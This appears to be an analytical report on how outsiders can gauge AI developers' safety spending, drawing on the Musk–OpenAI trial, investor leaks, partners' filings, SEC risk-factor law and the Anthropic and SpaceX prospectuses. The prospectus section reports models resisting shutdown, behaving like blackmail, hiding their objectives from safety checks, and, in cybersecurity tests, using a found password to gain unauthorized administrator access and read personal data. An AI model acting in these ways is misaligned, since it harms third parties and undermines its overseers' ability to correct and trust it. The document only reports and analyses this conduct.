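These terms left OpenAI free to put safety ahead of returns, but they did not commit it to any amount. They also protected the company against disappointed investors, as any risk warning does. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, read the term sheet at the time and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure." Microsoft's terms support his reading, since they allowed a return few donors could expect. Its return on its first $1 billion was capped at $500 billion, or 500 times the investment, according to a filing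 by Musk's lawyers cited in TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026).

### What the Musk trial added

The term sheet became an exhibit because Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

A lawsuit can force a private company to hand over documents that no investor could publish, but only those that bear on the legal claims. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial about the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The exhibits were therefore mostly about money, control and promises to donors. One was the nonprofit's 2016 tax return, which showed 52 employees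 and about $13 million in revenue and listed "building a safety team" among the year's achievements. Nonprofits have to make such returns public anyway, but once OpenAI moved its main operations into the partnership in 2019, the returns no longer covered most of its spending.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified at the trial that about 200 people worked on safety. According to Lopatto and Field, he counted the teams working on safeguards and evaluations, preparedness for severe risks, alignment, and the written rules for how models should behave, as well as some investigators. Another company might not count the last two groups. There is also no earlier figure to compare it with. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that OpenAI decided in 2024 to dissolve both her AGI Readiness team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under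 human control (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Kolter said other teams had taken over some of that research. Without staff numbers from before and after these changes, outsiders can't tell whether the effort grew or shrank.

According to leaked figures reported in the press and cited in *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of about minus 122 percent. This implies a loss of about $7 billion and costs of nearly $13 billion. If the 200 people cost $2 million each per year, which is only a guess, their pay came to $100 million for the quarter, or about 0.8 percent of those costs. Safety researchers also run experiments on expensive chips, and their computing bill could be several times their pay, but neither the testimony nor the leak includes a figure for it.

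### Leaks from Anthropic and xAI

Smalera's reconstruction of Anthropic's finances, based partly on leaked investor materials, gives revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and a projection of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, adds that Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. These figures imply computing costs of about $3.4 billion and $6.1 billion.

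Rolfes subtracts the computing bill from revenue to get gross margins of 29 and 44 percent. This treats all computing as a cost of serving customers. If part of it went to training new models or to safety experiments, the true margins were higher. The leaked ratio does not show how Anthropic divided the computing among these uses, so it does not reveal safety spending either.

Less has emerged about xAI. In 2025 the press obtained figures that bankers had shown to prospective lenders, which put xAI's cash burn at about $1 billion a month. Musk disputed the figures. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that at the OpenAI trial he agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI was subject to it. He did not say how much xAI budgets to address that risk.

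### Reading OpenAI's losses in Microsoft's accounts

A partner's filings are more reliable than leaks because its officers are legally responsible for them, but the partner reports what matters to its own shareholders.

Microsoft has used the equity method for its stake in OpenAI. Under this method, an investor with significant influence over a company, but not control, records its share of that company's profit or loss in its own results. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release shows that OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in July to September 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* relays an estimate of OpenAI's total loss, $11.5 billion, which equals roughly $3.1 billion divided by Microsoft's 27 percent stake.

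That calculation has two weaknesses. First, the $3.1 billion is the loss after Microsoft's tax relief. Microsoft's *Quarterly report 10-Q* (2026) gives pre-tax gains from OpenAI of $5.9 billion for July to December 2025 and $10.0 billion for October to December alone, so July to September must have brought a pre-tax loss of about $4.1 billion. Second, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent when OpenAI completed its restructuring, which was in October, after the quarter had ended. Microsoft put its earlier stake at 32.5 percent, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. The estimate of OpenAI's loss changes a good deal depending on which loss figure and which stake are used.

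| Microsoft's recorded loss | If its share was 27 percent | If its share was 32.5 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3.1 billion, after tax | $11.4 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | $15.2 billion | $12.6 billion |

The lower right figure is probably the best of the four, though Microsoft's share of losses under OpenAI's old profit-sharing structure may not have matched its stake exactly.

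Even this rough method soon stopped working. The $10.0 billion gain in the following quarter came mainly from the restructuring, not from a share of OpenAI's profit. When a company issues shares to others at a high price, an existing investor owns a smaller part of a company with more assets, and accounting rules can treat the difference as a gain. From July to September 2026, the stake added $207 million to Microsoft's net income, although OpenAI was reportedly losing billions of dollars a month.

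Microsoft's sales to OpenAI are easier to interpret. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that they came to $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, and that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that the sales reached $10 billion in the next quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. An outsider can infer that Microsoft was billing OpenAI at a rate of about $40 billion a year. That figure covers both computing and a share of OpenAI's sales, and it leaves out other suppliers. Microsoft has no reason to report which of OpenAI's teams used its chips, and may not know.

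### Anthropic in the accounts of Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceX

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, when it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to Smalera. Amazon and Alphabet have mostly revalued their Anthropic holdings when new investors paid a higher price, rather than recording a share of its losses as Microsoft did with OpenAI's. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from Anthropic. Doubling or halving Anthropic's safety budget that quarter would not have changed the gain unless the news had altered the share price.

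SpaceX's Form S-1 revealed far more about Anthropic's costs. Citing the filing, Smalera reports that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, under a contract that runs to May 2029. SpaceX's investors needed to know about the contract because of its importance to the company's revenue, so the public learned of one of Anthropic's largest known obligations more than four months before Anthropic published its own accounts. Rolfes adds that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may pay less than the reported total of over $40 billion.

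Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, so the filing implies that Anthropic pays at most about $5,700 per chip per month, or less than $8 an hour. If Anthropic used 1 percent of the site for safety research, that share would be worth $150 million a year, and 10 percent would be worth $1.5 billion. SpaceX would receive the same payment in both cases, so its disclosures would not show the difference.

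### Could investors simply ask?

Some investors who put in billions have the leverage to demand a safety budget, though that may not replace public disclosure. Lopatto and Field report testimony that Microsoft supplied more than 90 percent of OpenAI's early investment and had a right to approve some transactions. OpenAI has also had trouble filling its latest funding round, which should make it more willing to answer a large fund's questions.

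But large investors and bidders do not always get access to a company's board or records. Court filings that emerged in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or right to send an observer to board meetings. In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets and asked for access to its "books, and records". Altman turned them down. OpenAI called the offer a sham, and its lawyers made the offer letter public by filing it in court, as Fortune (2025) reported.

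Whether investors want a figure for safety spending is a bigger difficulty than whether they have the leverage to get one. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that investors who funded OpenAI in 2024 obtained a right to repayment if it did not change its structure within two years. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* suggests they probably wanted the change because the existing operating agreement put the mission above profit, while directors of the proposed public benefit corporation would have to balance the two. These investors evidently had the leverage to win a major concession, and they used it to weaken the mission's priority over their returns. An investor might still want the safety figure, since a serious accident or a new regulation could destroy the value of the shares. An investor who thought the company spent too much on safety would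 also want it.

An investor who learned a developer's safety budget could rarely publish it. The confidentiality terms forbid this, and bad publicity would hurt an investor who already owns shares. Such terms usually allow disclosures that the law requires, which is how a listed partner can report on a private developer. But a $1 billion safety budget at OpenAI would equal less than 0.3 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue, and it would be OpenAI's expense, so Microsoft would have little reason to mention it. The private answer is still useful to the investor, because a false one could lead to a lawsuit for securities fraud.

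Investors' contractual rights to information normally end when a company goes public, and an SEC rule called Regulation FD then restricts what the company can tell them privately. If Anthropic now gives a large shareholder a material fact about its safety budget, it must also tell the public, unless the shareholder agrees to keep the information confidential.

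## What AI risk factors in annual reports disclose and leave out

After a company lists, its large shareholders mostly have to rely on the same documents as everyone else. The risk factors section is where the company must write about danger. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have discussed AI in their risk factors for years, so their annual reports give a fair idea of what an AI developer discloses well after it lists.

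### What Item 105 requires

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main rules on the non-financial content of filings, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The company must explain concisely how each risk affects it. Item 105 discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any business, and a company that lists them anyway must put them at the end of the section under a separate heading. If the section runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary. FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors* adds that the company must write in plain English.

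The SEC first suggested lists of risk factors in 1964, for speculative offerings. It required them for all offerings in 1982 and extended them to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In 2020 it changed the wording of Item 105 from the "most significant" factors to the "material" ones. According to the National Law Review, it hoped companies would focus on what reasonable investors care about and drop generic warnings.

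A company can satisfy Item 105 while revealing very little. Suppose a developer warns that criminals could use its models to design a weapon, which could lead to lawsuits and stricter regulation. This is a risk factor, but it lacks the probability and date that a forecast would give. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that risk disclosures rarely quantify likelihood. To train a model to predict which risks would come true, its researchers had to turn companies' warnings into questions with deadlines, then look for the answers in later filings.

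The word "could" in the sentence about weapons leaves open whether anyone has tried, so that sentence isn't an admission either. It also doesn't describe what the developer does about the risk, such as how it screens requests or what the screening costs. Item 105 doesn't require that, and the SEC's staff has long objected to reassuring language in risk factors because it weakens the warning. A separate rule from 2023 requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risk and who oversees it, but the SEC has no equivalent rule for AI.

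### What the SEC's 2026 proposals would change

The SEC's May 2026 proposal on filer categories would let every company that is not a large accelerated filer leave risk factors out of its 10-Ks and 10-Qs. The SEC estimates that this would exempt about 81 percent of reporting companies, which account for only 6.5 percent of the market value of shares held by outside investors. None of the SEC's proposals so far would rewrite the risk factor rule itself, Item 105.

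Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would stay in the large category, so their requirements would not change. SpaceX and Anthropic would not have to include risk factors in an annual report until the one for 2031, due in early 2032, because the proposed five-year wait to enter that category applies to every newly listed company, whatever its size. The SEC asks in the proposal whether the very largest newcomers need so long. Risk factors would still be compulsory in a prospectus, and both companies might include them in their annual reports anyway, since the warnings can serve as a defense in court.

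In a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, SEC Chairman Atkins recalled that as a commissioner in 2005 he expected the risk factor section to be two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night." It is now one of the longest sections in a typical annual report. He suggested two possible remedies. The SEC or someone else could publish a standard list of risks common to most companies, and each company would simply refer to it. Or the SEC could protect companies from fraud claims for not mentioning well-publicized events likely to affect most businesses.

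Either idea could remove a lot of general text about AI, such as the warning that AI regulation is uncertain, but neither should excuse a developer from discussing its own models. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that business and investors disagree about legal protection. The US Chamber of Commerce supports it. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that when a risk is common, investors most need to know how a particular company is exposed and what its contingency plans are.

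The law firm Hunton expected a broader proposal on Regulation S-K that might cover risk factors. The SEC's next step, in November, was to propose *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which would amend several items of Regulation S-K but not Item 105, the item on risk factors.

### How many companies warn about AI

Most large US companies now name AI as a material risk in their annual reports. The Conference Board, a business research group, and the data firm ESGAUGE examined the annual reports of companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) reports that 72 percent named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. Fortune (2025) gives 58 percent for 2024 and notes that the count used a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and automation.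 A later release, PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), raises the 2025 figure to 83 percent. The two 2025 figures may cover different sets of reports, since the earlier one included only filings made by August 15 and most companies file their report for a year early in the following year.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot", covering nearly every US company that files the form, about 7,000 a year. The share that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. The share is lower among smaller companies. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, so many of these warnings come from firms that don't consider AI part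 of what they sell.

The Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, instead compared the wording of each company's risk factors in 2024 and 2025 (Greaves, 2025, *S&P 500's Automation Anxieties*). According to Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*, 380 of the 503 filings, or 76 percent, had added or expanded a passage on AI. This method is less likely to count paragraphs that companies copy from year to year, though a longer passage can still be vague.

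Companies mostly name risks to themselves. In the Conference Board's study, 38 percent of companies cited damage to their reputation and about 20 percent cited cybersecurity, according to Carrier Management (2025). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI risk statements of 50 companies and labeled the 444 relevant sentences by hand. The ten largest technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, averaged 17 sentences on legal risk, 11 on competition, and 8 on harms that also affect society, such as misuse, bias and privacy. None of the 50 companies discussed dangerous capabilities, the researchers' category for abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as weapons development.

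### How specific the warnings are

Researchers often call AI risk factors boilerplate, but few have measured how much of the wording is boilerplate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found vague and hypothetical wording in every group they examined, but acknowledged that they had no systematic way to count it.

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) measured how specific the AI disclosures were in 9,821 annual reports by companies listed in the UK. They had a language model grade each AI passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A passage is boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in almost any report. It is moderate if it names a particular area of risk without explaining how harm would come about or what the company is doing. It is substantive if it describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example of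 a substantive passage is one stating that a company has set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with EU law by a given date, which is the kind of disclosure that would reveal safety spending.

In 2025, 41.2 percent of the UK reports mentioned AI as a risk, and only 4.3 percent counted as substantive. But Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the grade that most of its passages received, so a report with one detailed paragraph and three vague ones did not count as substantive. The 4.3 percent therefore understates how many reports contain at least one useful passage. Companies also get higher grades for describing their controls. UK annual reports often do this next to each risk, but American lawyers tend to keep such descriptions out of the risk factors, so a US company that follows the SEC staff's advice could get a low grade.

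Mentions of harm that had already happened were much rarer still. Jaworski and Sutton found them in seven reports out of the whole collection.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) looks for the same gap in 18,229 filings, dated from January 2015 to September 2026, by 328 companies involved in at least one AI incident. The risk factors in their annual and quarterly reports contained 7,495 passages about AI, of which 2,367, or 32 percent, named a specific type of AI risk. In current reports, filed on Form 8-K, only 231 of 9,974 AI passages did, or about 2 percent. The low share is unsurprising because companies use current reports for earnings announcements and other news, but it means outsiders will learn little about AI incidents from them.

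### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

The table compares how the four companies wrote about AI in the risk factors of their annual reports for fiscal 2024.

| Company | Misuse by others | Loss of control over a model | Cost of safeguards | Figure for that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Yes, in general terms | No | Yes, as "significant resources" | None |
| Microsoft | Partly, as poor practice by "others" | No | Only a remark that people may need to review some output | None |
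| Meta | Yes, in most detail | No | Not for AI models specifically | None |
| Amazon | No | No | No | None |

Alphabet warned that its AI products could produce harmful or inaccurate content, infringe copyright and weaken privacy or security, and that unintended uses of its tools could affect human rights and other social concerns. It was the only one of the four to connect AI risk with spending on prevention. It wrote that it had devoted significant resources to testing and maintaining its products and would continue to do so, but might not find every problem in time. "Significant" could mean $50 million or $5 billion for a company with revenue of $350 billion that year.

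Microsoft listed flawed training methods, biased data and offensive or illegal output as risks. It acknowledged that inadequate practices "by Microsoft or others" could harm individuals or society. It also identified OpenAI as one of the developers whose AI it sells.

Meta disclosed the most about misuse because it had released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and so had to warn that others might use them for cyberattacks, disinformation or worse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote its statement that it "may not have insight into, or control over," what third parties do. Meta also described heavy spending on safety and security, but this was mostly for policing its social networks.

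Amazon had no risk factor devoted to AI. The subject came up in passing, in warnings about competitors, regulation and the supply of chips.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that the big technology companies tend to blame outsiders for AI's harms and rarely acknowledge their own part. That describes Meta's wording fairly well, though a company that gives away its model weights does lose control of what others do with them. Microsoft's and Alphabet's warnings fit the conclusion less well, because both companies concede that their own development work could go wrong.

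None of the four warned that a model might act against its developer's wishes or escape its control. The omission may be lawful, because the duty is to disclose what is material to investors in the whole group. Lawyers for a company that earns most of its money from advertising or retail can argue that such an event is too remote. That argument would be weaker for Anthropic, whose only business is AI.

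### The SEC staff's position of June 2024

On June 24, 2024, Erik Gerding, who then headed the SEC division that reviews company filings, published a statement on what his staff would look for in disclosures about AI. He pointed out that existing rules already require a company to discuss AI where it is material to the description of its business, its risk factors, management's discussion, the financial statements or the account of how its board oversees risk.

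Gerding's staff would check whether a company had defined what it meant by AI and whether its disclosure addressed its actual or planned use of AI. They would also check whether the disclosure was tailored to the company instead of boilerplate, and in proportion to how much AI mattered to the company. The company also needed a reasonable basis for any claims about AI's prospects, so a chief executive who announces that AI will halve costs should already have some analysis that supports the number.

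Staff statements have no legal force, and the usual consequence of ignoring this one would be a letter with questions. Its requirement of a reasonable basis applied to claims about prospects, so it was most useful against exaggerated optimism. In it, the staff did not ask any company to disclose how much it spends on making AI safe. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) notes that the SEC has still adopted no specific rules on AI disclosure, although its own Investor Advisory Committee has recommended some.

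### When a hypothetical risk has already happened

The word "could" causes the most legal trouble in a risk factor. A company that writes that a harm could occur when it knows the harm has occurred gives readers the wrong impression, even if each word is true. Under *Macquarie*, saying nothing about data leaks would not be a half-truth, but warning of a possible leak while knowing of an actual one may be.

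Shareholders accused Alphabet of leaving a known privacy flaw in Google+, its social network, out of its risk factors. Between 2015 and March 2018, the flaw let outside developers see profile information that users had marked private. According to the shareholders, Google's lawyers and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators and comparisons with a scandal Facebook was facing at the time. Google fixed the flaw without disclosing it. Alphabet had warned in its 2017 annual report that privacy problems could damage its reputation, and in its quarterly reports in April and July 2018 it said that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October, and Alphabet's share price fell.

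A trial court dismissed the case. In 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, revived the claims about the two quarterly reports. It held that describing a risk as only a possibility can mislead if the risk has already come about. Alphabet had argued that the flaw was no longer a risk because engineers had repaired it, but the court thought the discovery itself could still seriously damage a company that depends on users' trust. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, before any court decided whether the shareholders' account was true.

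The Cambridge Analytica scandal at Facebook, now Meta, led to a more difficult case. The political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook learned of the misuse in 2015, but its annual report for 2016 warned only that improper access to user data *could* harm its business and reputation. The full story came out in March 2018, and shareholders sued over the fall in the stock.

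Facebook's best argument was that its warning concerned harm to the business. The data had leaked, but in early 2017 the business hadn't suffered, and the company had no reason to think it would. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that Facebook had presented improper access as hypothetical when it had already occurred, and that shareholders did not have to show Facebook knew its reputation would suffer. The dissenting judge thought the warning was about future harm to the company and was accurate when Facebook made it.

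Other federal appeals courts have taken different approaches. The Sixth Circuit, in an unpublished decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, treated risk factors as statements about what could go wrong in the future, not about what has already gone wrong. The Supreme Court heard arguments in Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it about two weeks later without deciding the case. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore remains binding in that circuit, where Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

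Suppose a listed developer warns in its annual report that criminals could use its models to break into computer networks. Two months earlier, its security team found that a customer had used a model to rob a bank, but the press has not noticed. Under the Ninth Circuit's majority view, the warning may well be misleading if the robbery is material. Under the dissent's view, the answer depends on whether the warning was about break-ins or about their effect on the developer's business. The Sixth Circuit would probably clear the company. To win damages for fraud in either circuit, shareholders would also have to prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly and that they lost money as a result.

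Many companies now avoid the problem by writing that an event "has occurred in the past and may occur again." This is more accurate but not very informative, because a developer could use the same sentence after finding a few fake accounts or after a major attack. A developer that blocks thousands of abusive users a month also has to decide which incidents are serious enough to mention separately, and no court has yet explained how it should decide.

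Bloomberg Government reports that Nasdaq has asked the SEC to state in Regulation S-K that risk factors concern only future events. Such a rule would give companies a strong defense against suits like those over Google+ and Cambridge Analytica. It would also make the word "could" in a risk factor a much weaker sign that the event has not already happened.

### Legal protection or accountable statements

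Atkins calls risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers," and the law gives companies a reason to write them that way. Under a 1995 statute, a company is generally not liable to private plaintiffs for a forecast that turns out wrong if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompanied it. The statute doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar doctrine of their own, called "bespeaks caution." A company gains protection by listing every danger it can think of and risks a lawsuit by leaving one out. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a warning about misuse is there because the company's engineers are worried or because its lawyers are thorough.

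The SEC introduced the summary requirement in 2020 to shorten these sections. According to Atkins, some companies may have cut their text, but many more kept it all and added a summary.

The same legal pressure is also a reason to take risk factors seriously. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recommends them as a defense but cautions that disclosing them "is, in itself, risky." Executives and lawyers check each sentence because shareholders can use it against the company later. A developer's blog post about safety can also lead to a fraud claim, but nobody has to certify it, and the SEC's staff does not routinely review it. Still, the threat can be small for a large company. Alphabet's $350 million settlement equaled about a day and a quarter of its 2024 profit.

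Legal review makes false statements less likely, but it doesn't make vague ones more precise. If Alphabet replaced "significant resources" with a dollar amount, it would have to calculate the amount, defend the definition and explain any later fall. The vaguer phrase carries almost no legal risk. Fear of liability can therefore keep safety spending figures out of risk factors even when the number would reflect well on the company.

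Investors may learn more from changes in the text. The economists Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared US companies' reports from one year to the next and found that the companies that changed their wording most later had lower stock returns. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative about those returns. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that most investors had not compared them with earlier ones. The same comparison can show when a developer starts to warn of a new kind of misuse or replaces "could" with "has", but readers would still need other sources to learn what happened and what the company spent in response.

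## What the Anthropic and SpaceX prospectuses say about safety

Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's own models might escape its control. None of the fiscal 2024 annual reports of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon contained this warning. SpaceX, where xAI is one part of a much larger business, had published its prospectus five months earlier, in May 2026. These are the first US listing documents from companies that were already training frontier models. They show what a listing reveals beyond the leaks and partners' accounts that outsiders previously had to rely on.

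### The dangers Anthropic describes

Risk factors fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts their length at 69,800 words, the most in a comparison of selected technology listings. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, came second with 50,400, and Meta used 15,600 when it listed as Facebook in 2012. Length alone is weak evidence of candor, since many of those words concern ordinary subjects such as competition and computing contracts. But *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the 18 risks in Anthropic's summary is that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not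 intend.

The most quoted warning is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Anthropic acknowledges that people at the company share this concern. It considers the danger greatest when people misuse AI systems, turn them into weapons or give them a high degree of autonomy. According to Mills, Anthropic also warns that AI could try to manipulate people, and that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown.

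A passage about Anthropic's internal use of its models is more specific. Nolan quotes Anthropic as writing that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model in that position could plant vulnerabilities in the company's systems or in the training of later models, or undermine the research meant to detect such behavior.

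Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." Mills reports a related warning that models could work on their own faster than human reviewers can check them.

These admissions make it harder to judge safety work by its cost. If models become harder to test, a developer could double its safety budget and still know less about its models than it did the year before. If models do a growing share of the research, spending would shift from salaries to computing, and a headcount such as Zico Kolter's figure of 200 people for OpenAI would reflect less of the effort each year.

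Anthropic's warnings about misuse are closer to what Meta had already written about its Llama models. Anthropic names malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and says criminals have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks. It thinks misuse in biology could do even more harm. It also warns that AI could concentrate wealth and power, and that authoritarian governments could use it for surveillance.

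The most directly financial warning concerns insurance. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, could cover. The company would bear the uninsured loss until its assets ran out, and the victims would bear the rest. Outsiders would also lose a useful signal about the developer's safeguards, because an insurer would have to examine them to set a premium, and a high premium would suggest that it thought them weak.

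### Incidents and a change in the amended filing

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and read a person's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

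That finding addresses the models' motives and is less reassuring about containment, because a model that follows its instructions can still attack the wrong target and harm a stranger. Anthropic also made the finding itself, and investors have no easy way to check it.

The account is much more informative than the common statement that an event "has occurred in the past and may occur again". It also gives Anthropic some protection under the Ninth Circuit's decisions on Google+ and Cambridge Analytica, since it would be hard to accuse the company of presenting these intrusions as hypothetical. Later incidents may take longer to become public because they would not clearly require a Form 8-K.

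Anthropic changed its risk factors within a week of publishing them. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in the November 2 amendment that its internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published framework for matching safeguards to its models' capabilities. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Rijo explains that reaching it would trigger extra safety rules.

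Few risk factors are this precise about timing. Anthropic gave a rough date ("imminently") based on its own estimates, whereas most companies would have written only that progress could accelerate. Investors would still have to guess what the extra rules would cost.

The threshold for stricter safeguards is also close to what Anthropic tells investors it needs to achieve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing's first version by a writer who covers AI, concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

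### What safety could cost the business

A developer's safety position can hurt its business in ways that its safety budget doesn't show. Anthropic would not agree to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

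According to Nolan, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Among other risks, Nolan also highlights possible nationalization and the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

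When a company loses a contract because of its principles, accountants do not record the lost revenue as an expense. Even a complete account of the money, staff time and computing power that Anthropic spends on safety would therefore omit any revenue it lost this way.

Anthropic's computing contracts create the opposite pressure. In the amendment, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. It had left that total blank a week earlier, when Mowshowitz estimated the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Rijo says they extend over the next two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, or $3.7 billion a month, although the actual payments are unlikely to be even.

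Customers can cut their use of Anthropic's models fairly quickly, but Anthropic must pay some suppliers minimum amounts regardless of demand. Mills reports Anthropic's warning that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A long interruption that prevented it from releasing competitive models would therefore be very expensive. A shorter pause in training would cost less than these obligations suggest, because the company could use some of the idle chips to serve customers. According to Mowshowitz, it also had $131 billion on hand before the offering.

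Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. If building the best models conflicted with safety, the people who control the company would choose between them, and Anthropic did not have to say how they would choose.

### Who controls Anthropic

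As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the purpose named in its charter. The cover of the prospectus gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." This balancing duty legally allows the directors to spend money on safety at the expense of profit, but doesn't require them to spend any particular amount.

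Under Delaware law, only shareholders may sue over a public benefit corporation's failure to balance these interests. If the company is listed, they must hold at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A person harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground, even though the directors are supposed to consider that person's interests.

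Five classes of stock divide the profits and the votes.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
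| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It can elect most of the board, which can replace the chief executive, so it has strong formal power over how the company handles safety. Its ability to elect a majority of directors also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Rijo notes that a controlled company may opt out of some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors.

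The co-founders' 50.1 percent of the vote comes from a single Class F share, so it doesn't depend on how much ordinary stock they own. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that they sold 23.65 million shares in the offering. At $83 each, the sale raised about $1.96 billion and did not reduce their Class F votes.

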